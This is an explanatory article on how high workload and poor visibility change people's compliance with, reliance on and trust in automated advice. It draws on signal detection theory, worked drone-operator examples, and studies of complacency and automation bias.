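# How workload and poor visibility change people's use of automated advice

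## What counts as depending on automated advice?

Automated advice is an alert, classification, cue or recommendation from a machine that a person may accept or reject. Examples include a collision warning in a cockpit and a box that software draws around a suspicious object in a video feed. People often receive such advice when they are busiest or can see least, partly because designers build it for those moments. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long measured how high workload and poor visibility change the way people use it. Their results are easy to misread unless the reader separates three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false: that people follow more of the advice, that people follow more of the advice that is wrong, and that people say they trust it more.

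A drone operator working at dusk may have to steer the aircraft to its next waypoint, monitor a row of system gauges, and search the camera picture for vehicles. Software draws a red marker around a dark shape beside a road and labels it a target. The operator can report a target at once, zoom in first, or ignore the marker and go back to the gauges. The operator also has to decide whether the lack of markers in the rest of the picture means there are no targets there.

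### Compliance, reliance and trust

Compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation when it comes, as when the operator reports a target because the marker is there. Reliance, in the narrow sense, means assuming all is well and not checking while the automation is silent, as when the operator takes the unmarked part of the picture to be empty and goes back to the gauges. Dependence covers both, along with any other way people let automation guide their behaviour. In ordinary speech, most people call this "reliance".

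Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in 2001 in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment in which students kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end. Meyer built a general framework around the distinction in 2004 in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

Eye movements give one way to measure reliance and compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) put 39 student pilots through a mission much like the one above. Three of the four groups had a sound alert for failing gauges. Reliance showed in how little the pilots looked at the gauges in quiet periods. Pilots without an alert spent 13 percent of their looking time on the gauges, compared with under 6 percent for pilots with a perfect alert and almost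 19 percent for those whose alert missed three failures in ten. Compliance showed in how quickly pilots looked at the gauges once an alert sounded during a busy period. They took about 4 seconds with the perfect or the miss-prone alert, and 16 seconds with one that often gave false alarms. The two measures did not separate cleanly, because pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert also watched the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect one, even though it rarely missed a failure. Each group had only around ten pilots, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

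Researchers use "reliance" to mean different things. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) defines it as the share of task time during which the study's 17 US Army aviators had automation switched on. "Compliance" meant switching it on after a prompt, and "delegation" meant switching it on without one. An earlier review with Ranes as lead author defined reliance as making no attempt to override the automation, even when it errs. The 2025 finding that compliance rose with workload therefore means that aviators were more likely to hand over a task when prompted if their workload was high. It does not establish whether a busy drone operator would accept a wrong target label.

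Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it without acting on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and people act on the intention as far as circumstances allow. Workload and lack of time affect that last step. An operator may trust an aid and mean to use it, but not have the seconds it takes to switch it on. Conversely, the drone operator may trust the marker no more at dusk than at noon, and accept it at dusk only because the gauges leave no time to zoom in. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and dependence by what people do.

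Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, combines the two definitions by proposing that people weigh their attitude against perceived risk before forming the intention. The attitude definition is more useful for studying workload and visibility because it allows behaviour to change while trust stays the same.

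Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust can become miscalibrated during a single flight. If the marking software gets worse as the light fades, a level of operator trust that was about right in the afternoon will be too high by evening.

### Using advice badly

The usual terms for poor use of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described misuse as relying on it too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. For a single piece of advice, misuse means accepting it when it is wrong and disuse means rejecting it when it is correct.

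These definitions leave open whether misuse should be judged by the decision or by its outcome. Suppose the marking software is right nine times in ten and the operator can make out almost nothing. Accepting the software's marks is then sensible, but one time in ten it will produce an error that an experimenter scores as misuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, uses both standards. It explains misuse as a poor decision, relying on an aid when a rational person would have ignored it, but measures it by outcome, as the chance of error on occasions when the aid was wrong. To relate the two, a researcher needs to know how much weight the advice deserved.

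Automation bias and complacency are explanations for misuse, though authors also use both terms for the behaviour itself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking other evidence. Mosier and Skitka, quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues, coined the term for treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The drone operator shows this bias by reporting the target without zooming in, despite being able to. Complacency is checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An older definition, "a low index of suspicion", lacks this benchmark, so a pilot who sensibly ignores the gauges when the alert is perfect would count as complacent.

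### Errors of the aid and errors of the person

In signal detection theory, a real target is a signal. Marking it is a hit, and leaving it unmarked is a miss. Marking a shadow is a false alarm, and leaving the shadow alone is a correct rejection. An aid's overall accuracy does not show which kind of error it makes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) illustrates this with two aids. Student participants used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred on half of the 80 trials.

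| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Trials right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 48 of 80 | about 1.4 |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 48 of 80 | about 1.4 |

The last column gives sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", which measures how well a person or machine tells signal from noise. To calculate it, convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores (positions on a normal curve, in standard deviations) and subtract the second from the first:

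d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A worked example in Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, which gives 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 if the z-scores aren't rounded before adding. A score of zero would mean no ability to discriminate. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z-score, so Dixon and colleagues counted half an error wherever a participant had made none. Applying the same correction to the aids gives the figures in the table.

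The two aids are equally good at telling failures from normal running, but they differ in response bias, which is how readily an aid signals a failure. One common measure of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. It is about −1.5 for the false-alarm-prone aid and +1.5 for the miss-prone one. A designer can choose the bias by moving the alert threshold. According to Wickens and colleagues, designers have generally set the threshold low, accepting many false alerts to miss few events.

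That choice makes a larger share of the aid's alerts false when real events are rare. At the rates in the Claremont example, if ten of 1,000 objects were targets, the aid would mark nine of them, but it would also mark 297 of the other 990 objects, so only about 3 percent of its markers would be right. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms often cause disuse, and that many occur because designers set the threshold without considering how often the event occurs.

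Likewise, an operator who reports more targets under pressure may have become readier to say yes without getting any better at telling vehicles from shadows. Counting the targets found can't separate greater readiness from better discrimination, because a lower threshold for saying yes increases both hits and false alarms.

### Hard judgments, other tasks and short time

Workload is the demand that work makes on a person's limited mental capacity. Wickens and colleagues define it for the operator without automation, which separates the difficulty of the job from any relief the aid gives. They also distinguish two sources of workload, and the drone scene contains both. One is the difficulty of the task itself. The shape beside the road is hard to tell from a shadow, even for an operator with nothing else to do. The other is concurrent load, which comes from tasks done at the same time, such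 as monitoring the waypoint and the gauges. The operator might well identify the shape by zooming in, but would neglect something else while doing so. Time pressure can also prevent checking. If the drone will pass the road in three seconds, even an undistracted operator may be unable to check an easy judgment.

Experiments mix these sources of difficulty more often than their titles suggest. For Wickens and colleagues, "high workload" meant that a gauge failed while the pilot was inspecting a target, which is concurrent load. Dixon and colleagues gave students a second task and a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read, so the judgment was hard as well. Dzindolet and colleagues showed photographs of terrain, about half of them with a camouflaged soldier, for roughly three quarters of a second each. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the short exposure limited what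 they saw without putting them under time pressure.

Researchers measure workload through people's own ratings, their task performance, or physiological recordings. Ranes and colleagues collected all three. Their aviators ran four tasks at once and occasionally moved a slider to rate their workload, while the software logged task scores and response times. The team also recorded eye movements and heart activity but left those data out of the published analysis. Aviators who had automation on for more of the time scored better, by about one point for every extra 10 percent of use, but rated their workload no lower. Whether automation appears to reduce workload therefore depends on how workload is measured.

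### Whose view is impaired

Dusk also reduces the evidence people can see. Aviation uses the term "degraded visual environment" for conditions, such as dust, snow, fog or darkness, that remove much of the outside view. For automated advice, it matters a great deal whether these conditions also impair the machine's sensors.

If the marking software uses a heat-sensing camera while the operator watches the feed from an ordinary one, darkness impairs only the operator's view, and the advice becomes more valuable relative to the operator's own eyes. If the software uses the same dim picture as the operator, its error rate probably rises too, and its errors may fall on the same shapes that the operator finds ambiguous. The operator then needs more help but is less able to notice that the help has got worse. Zooming in on a dark blur may not expose a wrong marker, because the same blur caused the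 software's error.

The soldier photographs are closer to the heat-camera case because the brief exposure handicapped the participants but not the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that the aid scanned the photograph for contrasts, which suggests a shared source of evidence, but the researchers had fixed the aid's accuracy in advance at 60, 75 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Their results therefore can't show what people do when the same fog obscures the view of both the person and the aid.

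### Right advice and wrong advice

The rate at which people follow advice doesn't by itself show whether following it helped them. In the false-alarm-prone group of Dixon and colleagues, students agreed with 93 percent of the 40 true alerts and 35 percent of the 32 false ones, or about 48 of 72 alerts overall (two thirds). If a heavier workload raised that total to 51, the overall rate would be 71 percent whether the three extra alerts were true or false. If all three were true, the students would now be catching every failure the aid flagged. If all three were false, they would catch no more failures than before and would be accepting 44 percent of the false alerts.

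An aid can also give wrong advice by staying silent when there is a problem. Students with the aid that often missed problems went along with only 5 percent of its misses, because they kept watching the gauge themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues reported error rates separately for wrong and correct advice. Their participants, who saw the aid's verdict before giving their own, had an error rate of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers conclude that misuse was more likely than disuse, which is true per occasion, but disuse can still account for more errors in total. If the two rates are treated as simple proportions and the aid is right on 90 percent of 200 photographs, about 5 errors would occur when the advice was wrong and about 23 when participants failed to use correct advice. Which problem matters more therefore depends on whether a designer is worried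 about total errors or about the aid's rare failures.

Even separate rates need a comparison with people who had no aid. Someone who glimpses a camouflaged soldier for under a second will sometimes miss him without an aid, so part of that 0.27 may not be due to the advice. Similarly, a person who agrees with correct advice might have reached the same answer alone. Response times help distinguish people who followed the advice from those who worked out the answer themselves. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted nearly all of its true alerts, but took 1.7 seconds to respond to them. Students with a perfect aid took 0.4 seconds, and those who had no aid and found the failure themselves took 0.9 seconds. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were evidently checking the gauge before they agreed.

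## How much weight should advice get when a person is busy or cannot see well?

In signal detection theory, the standard for how much weight to give advice is the ideal observer. This is an imaginary decision-maker who sees only what the real operator sees, but combines it with the advice in the way that produces the fewest errors. Even the ideal observer follows some wrong advice, and can follow much more of it when visibility is poor.

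### Adding the advice to one's own view

Suppose the drone operator's software now labels every dark shape "target" or "no target". Let x be how much a shape looks like a vehicle to the operator. The values of x follow a bell curve centered on +d'/2 for vehicles and −d'/2 for shadows, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A better view makes d' larger, so the two curves overlap less.

An operator judging by eye alone needs to know how much more likely a vehicle is to produce a given x than a shadow is. Dividing the height of the vehicle curve at x by the height of the shadow curve gives e to the power d'x, whose logarithm is d'x. This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the shape's appearance favours a vehicle. It stays closer to zero in a poor view because the same appearance is weaker evidence.

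The advice has its own log-likelihood ratio. If the software is right with probability r, on vehicles and shadows alike, a "target" verdict is r/(1 − r) times as likely for a vehicle as for a shadow. For software that is right 84 percent of the time, this ratio is 5.25 and its natural logarithm is 1.66. A "no target" verdict has a log-likelihood ratio of −1.66.

If the software's errors are independent of the operator's, Bayes' rule allows the two numbers to be added. With vehicles and shadows equally common, and both kinds of error equally costly, the ideal observer accepts a "target" verdict whenever

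d'x + ln(r / (1 − r)) > 0

or, rearranged, whenever x is above −ln(r / (1 − r)) / d'. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment on aided detection, gives the same cutoff in slightly different notation. Advice therefore moves the operator's cutoff for saying "target", and should move it further when the software is more reliable or the operator sees less.

### The same advice at noon, at dusk and in fog

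At noon the operator has a d' of 2, and the cutoff after a "target" verdict from the software is −0.83, so the operator should accept the verdict unless the shape looks distinctly like a shadow. Shadows average −1 on this scale, and 43 percent of them lie above the cutoff, so the ideal observer follows 43 percent of the software's wrong "target" verdicts. At dusk the operator's d' drops to 1, but the software uses a heat-sensing camera and is still right 84 percent of the time. The cutoff moves to −1.66 and the shadow average to −0.5, so the ideal observer follows 88 percent of the wrong "target" verdicts.

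| Situation | Operator's d' | Software right | Wrong "target" verdicts followed | Operator and software together | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 2 | 84% | 43% | 90% | 84% |
| Dusk, software unaffected | 1 | 84% | 88% | 85% | 69% |
| Fog, software impaired, weight adjusted | 1 | 69% | 62% | 74% | 69% |
| Fog, software impaired, noon weight kept | 1 | 69% | 88% | 72% | 69% |

Following more wrong advice in the dark is not in itself irrational. Out of 100 shapes, the software is wrong about 16. At noon, the ideal observer follows about 7 of those errors and wrongly overrules about 3 correct verdicts. At dusk, it follows about 14 errors and wrongly overrules about 1 correct verdict. That is twice as many errors followed, but an operator who ignored the software at dusk would get 31 shapes wrong instead of 15.

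Part of the increase comes from a reduced ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates this from a general readiness to accept advice by using two rates: how often people take correct advice when they would have been wrong alone, and how often they take wrong advice when they would have been right alone. For the ideal observer in this example, the first rate rises from 79 percent at noon to 95 percent at dusk, and the second rises from 33 to 82 percent. The observer therefore accepts more good and bad advice at dusk, and is worse at telling them apart.

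In fog the software is less accurate too. It is right 69 percent of the time, the same as an unbiased observer with a d' of 1, so its verdict deserves a weight of 0.80 instead of the noon weight of 1.66. The ideal observer follows 62 percent of the wrong "target" verdicts and is right 74 percent of the time. An operator who doesn't notice the change and keeps using the noon weight follows 88 percent of them and is right 72 percent of the time.

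The ideal cutoff in fog is −0.80, almost the same as at noon, because fog makes both the advice and the operator's own vision less reliable. The operator still follows wrong advice more often than at noon, but only because more shadows look like vehicles. An experimenter therefore can't infer from a rise in that rate that people are relying more on the aid.

An 88 percent rate is therefore ideal at dusk but excessive in fog. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, notes that they often ignore task difficulty when assessing whether people's reliance is appropriate. A higher raw rate also doesn't always mean more harm. In the computer simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), hard tasks with a poor AI produced the most overreliance (0.28), but the resulting harm, measured as regret, was moderate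 (0.17) because the simulated agents would have done badly alone too. Hard tasks with a good AI produced less overreliance (0.12) but the highest regret (0.44).

The worked example depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the operator and the software have independent evidence. If both look at the same blurred picture, adding the full weight of the software's verdict counts some of the evidence twice. In the extreme case, where the software applies a cutoff to exactly the impression the operator has, the advice adds no information and accuracy in fog stays at 69 percent.

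The other assumption is that targets are as common as shadows. If only 1 shape in 100 is a vehicle, the sum needs another term of about −4.60 for the prior odds, which outweighs any single verdict from this software. If the two errors are equally bad, the ideal observer would accept a correct "target" verdict 32 percent of the time at noon and less than 1 percent of the time at dusk. So when targets are rare, a poor view can be a reason to follow fewer markers. If missing a vehicle is much worse than a false alarm, that is a reason to follow more.

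### When a check is worth making

So far the operator has had to decide on whatever view was available. In practice the operator can get more evidence by zooming in, and pays for it with time taken from the gauges. Suppose the advice is wrong 10 percent of the time, an error costs 100 points, and a check catches 80 percent of errors without ever leading the operator to reject correct advice. The check is then worth

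0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 points.

The operator should zoom in during a quiet period, when doing so takes attention worth 5 points, but skip it during a busy period, when it takes attention worth 12. The busy operator will then accept 10 wrong verdicts in every 100 instead of 2, even though their trust has not changed and they are not complacent.

Skipping the check stops making sense once the advice is wrong more than 15 percent of the time, because a check is then worth more than 12 points. Poor visibility can raise the software's error rate, but it can also make the check less effective. If the software errs 20 percent of the time and zooming in on a blurry image catches only 40 percent of its errors, the check is still worth only 8 points, below the 12 needed to justify it.

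In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) studied whether advice can do harm by discouraging checks, even among people who weigh everything correctly. They modelled a person who receives advice, knows how reliable it is, and then chooses how much further evidence to pay for. They proved that the answer depends on how many states the world can be in. When there are only two, such as target or no target, advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision, whatever the actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of checking costs.

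With three possible states, advice can lower decision quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that greatly helps severely ill patients (3 points), slightly helps low-risk patients (1 point) and harms patients with a contraindication (−3 points). Before any advice, 60 percent of patients have the contraindication, 30 percent are low-risk and 10 percent are severely ill, and a clinician would find it worthwhile to order tests. Advice can make the clinician sure enough to stop testing and so miss information that would have improved the decision. The measure of decision quality leaves out the effort of testing, so the clinician may be sensible to save that effort even though patients get worse decisions on average. Where such harm is possible, making the advice gradually more informative can lower decision quality before raising it.

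The result for two states is reassuring for the drone operator only if the decision is simply "target or not". An operator who must distinguish between an enemy vehicle, a friendly vehicle and a shadow faces three states. The theorem also applies only if the operator knows how reliable the software is, and the operator in fog did not know this.

### How people compare with the ideal

In experiments without time pressure or other tasks, people give good advice too little weight. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had participants judge whether an image made of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the split was only 52 to 48. On some blocks of trials, participants first saw the judgment of an aid that they knew was right 93 percent of the time (a d' of 3). In the cover story, the dots were mineral samples and the aid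 was a chemical test, so the aid used evidence that the participants lacked.

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with a total of 113 people and compared the participants' aided sensitivity with what seven strategies would have produced. A positive figure in the table means the strategy would have produced higher sensitivity than the participants achieved.

| Strategy | Rule | Predicted minus observed d' |
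|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the aid's graded evidence with one's own, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the two equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Move one's cutoff by the ideal amount after each yes-or-no verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both say no | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leave every decision to the more sensitive party | +0.29 |
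| Probability matching | Defer to the aid on 93 percent of trials, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 |

The optimal contingent criterion is the rule worked out above for the drone operator. Participants performed much worse than this rule would allow, and would have done better by copying the aid every time. The aid still helped. In the first experiment, participants correctly identified 90 percent of orange images with it and 82 percent without it, and their false alarm rate fell from 14 to 10 percent. The aid alone would have correctly identified about 93 percent of orange images, with a false alarm rate of about 7 percent.

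In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence as well as a verdict. Participants' own d' was about 2 and the aid's was about 3, so ideal use of the aid's number would have given a combined d' of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. With the aid, participants reached roughly 2.5, no better than those who saw only the verdict. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

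Participants moved their cutoffs in the direction of the advice, but only about half as far as they should have. The shift was 0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, against an ideal of 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley could explain the data almost as well by assuming that people deferred to the aid on some trials, but the rate of deferring then had to range from never to always. They preferred the explanation that people moved their cutoffs too little, because it implied more consistency between people.

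A person whose cutoff shifts too little in response to advice will still overrule advice that looks plainly wrong, whereas a person who defers on a given trial will accept it however wrong it looks. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, used a numerical task at two levels of difficulty and found that a mixture of the two strategies fitted the data best. People seem able to give advice too little weight on most trials and too much on others.

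If the drone operator at dusk made only half the ideal shift, the operator would follow 63 percent of the wrong "target" verdicts instead of 88 percent, but would be right only 82 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the software alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, tested whether people close the gap to the ideal as conditions change, and found that they did not. Their performance with an aid fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they most needed to rely on it. People may well rely on advice more as a task gets harder and still fall further short of how much they should rely on it.

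People underuse automated advice when comparing faces as well as when judging coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, reanalyses five experiments in which people who compared faces with help from a recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people working together use each other's judgments much more efficiently than people use an aid, so the underuse isn't a general inability to combine opinions.

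These findings do not settle how busy operators use advice. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had only one task, knew how accurate the aid was, could look at each image for as long as they liked, and learned after every trial whether they were right. A drone operator in fog might have none of these advantages.

### Self-confidence against trust

Unlike the ideal observer, which knows how well it can see, real people have to estimate this, and their estimate affects whether they use an aid. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews early experiments suggesting that people use automation to the extent that their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. This resembles the ideal rule, with trust in place of the aid's reliability and self-confidence in place of the operator's own d'.

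The comparison leads to two rival predictions about task difficulty. If a harder task lowers people's self-confidence while their trust in the aid holds steady, they should depend on advice more. If the task is also harder for the aid, people will see it make more mistakes, so they should trust it less and depend on it less. It could be reasonable to depend on advice more at dusk, when only the operator's view gets worse, and less in fog, when the software's view does too. Researchers have tested the two predictions against each other in a collision-avoidance task, and others have studied drone operators in low light.

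Patton's three experiments suggest that people have to notice a task's difficulty before it changes their use of automation. The experiments measured whether people chose to turn the automation on, not whether they accepted a particular piece of its advice. In a warehouse-management task, a heavier workload did not change how often people used the automation, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. In a task of detecting hostile ships, which had four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, with the same ship task, use was linked to how heavy people felt the workload was and to changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

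People also judge their own ability poorly. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between people's unaided accuracy and how much they used automation, and later work showing that people are often overconfident on difficult tasks. An operator who still feels sure of a shape at dusk will treat a d' of 1 as if it were 2 and give the software too little weight.

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had an average d' of 2.31 and novices 1.32, a gap about as large as the drone operator's between noon and dusk. A diagnostic aid improved detection among the novices but produced no measurable improvement among the screeners, who were also much more self-confident. This could be because confident people discount advice, but a simpler explanation is that the screeners had less to gain. The difference between the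 groups in how much the aid helped fell just short of statistical significance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability in a shape-sorting task, also found clear benefits from an aid when the task was difficult.

### Learning how reliable the advice is

To give advice the right weight in fog, the operator has to learn that the software has become less reliable. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared several accounts of how people do this, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students were told whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning.

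A simple model of such learning is the delta rule, in which each outcome pulls the estimate part of the way towards itself:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall keeps two such estimates, one updated slowly and one quickly. In this model, people rely on the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that conditions have changed.

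Typical values from the study were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. With these values, someone who believes the software is right 84 percent of the time would lower that estimate to 81 percent after one error. After a second error in a row, the slow and fast estimates would differ by more than the threshold, so the person would switch to the fast one and their estimate would fall to about 35 percent. A gradual decline is harder to notice. If the software's accuracy slipped from 84 to 69 percent and its errors did not cluster, the slow estimate would need about 23 outcomes on average to get halfway to the new figure.

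Students varied a lot. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fit best for 7 to 47 percent, depending on the condition. The students only estimated reliability, and Strickland and colleagues did not model how people use those estimates to accept or reject advice. Outside the laboratory, operators may never find out whether a marker was right, so they may have no feedback to learn from.

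The students had no other task. Strickland and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people under a high workload may stop tracking how well the automation is doing and fall back on what they already believed until the workload drops. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang found that compliance, reliance and scores all rose over the session among 41 people who had to track a moving target and detect threats at the same time. Some adaptation evidently continues with two tasks, although practice alone could explain part of the rise. The result doesn't show whether the same people would have learned faster with one task.

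If a heavy workload does stop operators from learning, the danger grows as the aid becomes less accurate. A busy operator who flies into fog and still gives the software as much weight as at noon loses about two percentage points of accuracy when the software's accuracy drops to 69 percent. If it drops to 50 percent, which is chance, the operator will be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for someone who ignores the software.

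## What happens when the operator has other tasks to do?

People catch most of what an automated monitor misses when supervising it is their only task, but often don't when they have several tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In one experiment, they kept a drifting target centered with a joystick, managed fuel levels by switching pumps, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the system gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. In the other experiment, supervising the routine was the only task.

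Some participants used an automated routine that detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. When people had several tasks to do, those whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When people had only one task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

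### Complacency with several tasks

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be the same multi-task experiment. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the routine caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) and left 2 for the participant. At low reliability, it caught 9 (56 percent) and left 7. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the fault disappeared within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The experiment therefore tested reliance in the narrow sense.

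The researchers told all 24 participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. After the first 40 minutes, the group with varying reliability was catching more than 80 percent of the routine's failures, while the group with constant reliability still caught few of them. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up, although the two groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand in practice.

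Comparing the two groups gives better evidence of complacency than a low detection rate alone, because someone told to concentrate on two other tasks might sensibly neglect the third. Both groups had the same tasks and, on average, the same number of failures to catch. The group with varying reliability caught more of them without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the other group could probably have checked more without doing much worse at those tasks either.

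Within the constant-reliability group, people who had 7 failures to catch in each block did no better than those who had 2, even though they had more reason to watch the gauges. But with 24 participants split four ways, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between those subgroups. The researchers had predicted the main result from the psychologist Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the device always behaves the same way.

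The evidence that having several tasks caused the problem comes from comparing two experiments. Another experiment in the Navy report varied the workload more directly. Twenty-four people did the same three tasks by hand, and for most of them software took over one task for ten minutes at a time. When it took over tracking or fuel management, people monitored the gauges faster and perhaps more accurately, although the gain shrank with practice. They paid limited attention to the automated task. Afterwards they reported noticing 50 percent of the small deviations that the researchers had built into automated tracking, 40 percent in automated gauge monitoring, and 25 percent in automated fuel management.

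A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for the operator's attention.

### An alert that sounds while the pilot is busy

Parasuraman's participants had to notice failures without an alert. An audible alert should make this easier, because the operator no longer has to keep looking at the gauges. Wickens and colleagues tested such an alert in their drone simulation with 39 student pilots. Some gauges failed during quiet flight and others failed while the pilot was using the camera to inspect a target. Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot missed it, the screen then flashed red and an alarm sounded.

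| Alert | Failures caught, low load | Response time, low load | Failures caught, high load | Response time, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.2 s | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 2.2 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| 60% reliable, false-alarm-prone | 100% | 3.0 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| 60% reliable, miss-prone | 100% | 3.4 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

Wickens and colleagues found that when workload was low, all three alerts made pilots faster and none made them miss a failure. When workload was high, pilots with either imperfect alert did worse than pilots with no alert. The alert prone to false alarms reduced detection and speed the most.

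The eye-movement data help explain why. Busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after a false-alarm-prone alert, nearly as long as the 19 seconds that pilots without an alert took to look after a gauge failed. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took about 18 seconds longer to respond than those with the perfect one. Only 11.5 seconds of this came from looking later, and Wickens and colleagues attribute the rest to pilots studying the gauges to make sure the alert was true. The average response took 23 seconds and the limit was 30, so many of the missed failures were probably alerts that pilots meant to check but got to too late.

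When the miss-prone alert sounded, busy pilots looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect alert did. When it was silent, they watched the gauges more and the camera picture less. They spent 46 percent of their looking time on the picture, compared with 59 percent for pilots with the perfect alert and 56 percent for those with the false-alarm-prone one. They also found only 61 percent of the small camouflaged targets in the picture, compared with 82 percent for pilots with the perfect alert and 75 percent for those with the false-alarm-prone one.

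Lost attention can't fully explain the missed targets, because pilots with no alert looked at the picture only 50 percent of the time and found 89 percent of the targets. The differences in target detection were only marginally significant. None of the alerts had much effect on the pilots' main job of flying to assigned targets and reporting on them. Pilots protected that job at the expense of lower-priority tasks.

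Each pilot faced only ten gauge failures, spread over low and high load. If half came at high load, each would account for 20 percentage points of a pilot's high-load score. The statistical tests of detection also seem to cover only about 30 of the 39 pilots. The difference between 42 and 58 percent is therefore much less certain than the difference between either figure and 100 percent.

The label "60 percent reliable" is also easy to misread. The false-alarm-prone alert missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, so it sounded about 12 times, and 9 of those alerts were true. The 60 percent figure comes from setting the four errors against the ten failures, which leaves out all the time the alert was correctly silent. Three false alarms seem few to have caused such long delays, but the researchers had also told pilots in advance that the alert would tend to give false alarms.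 That warning may have made the pilots as suspicious as the false alarms did.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses separately reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this pattern in two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When alerts were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse detection of gauge failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They described compliance and reliance as "relatively independent".

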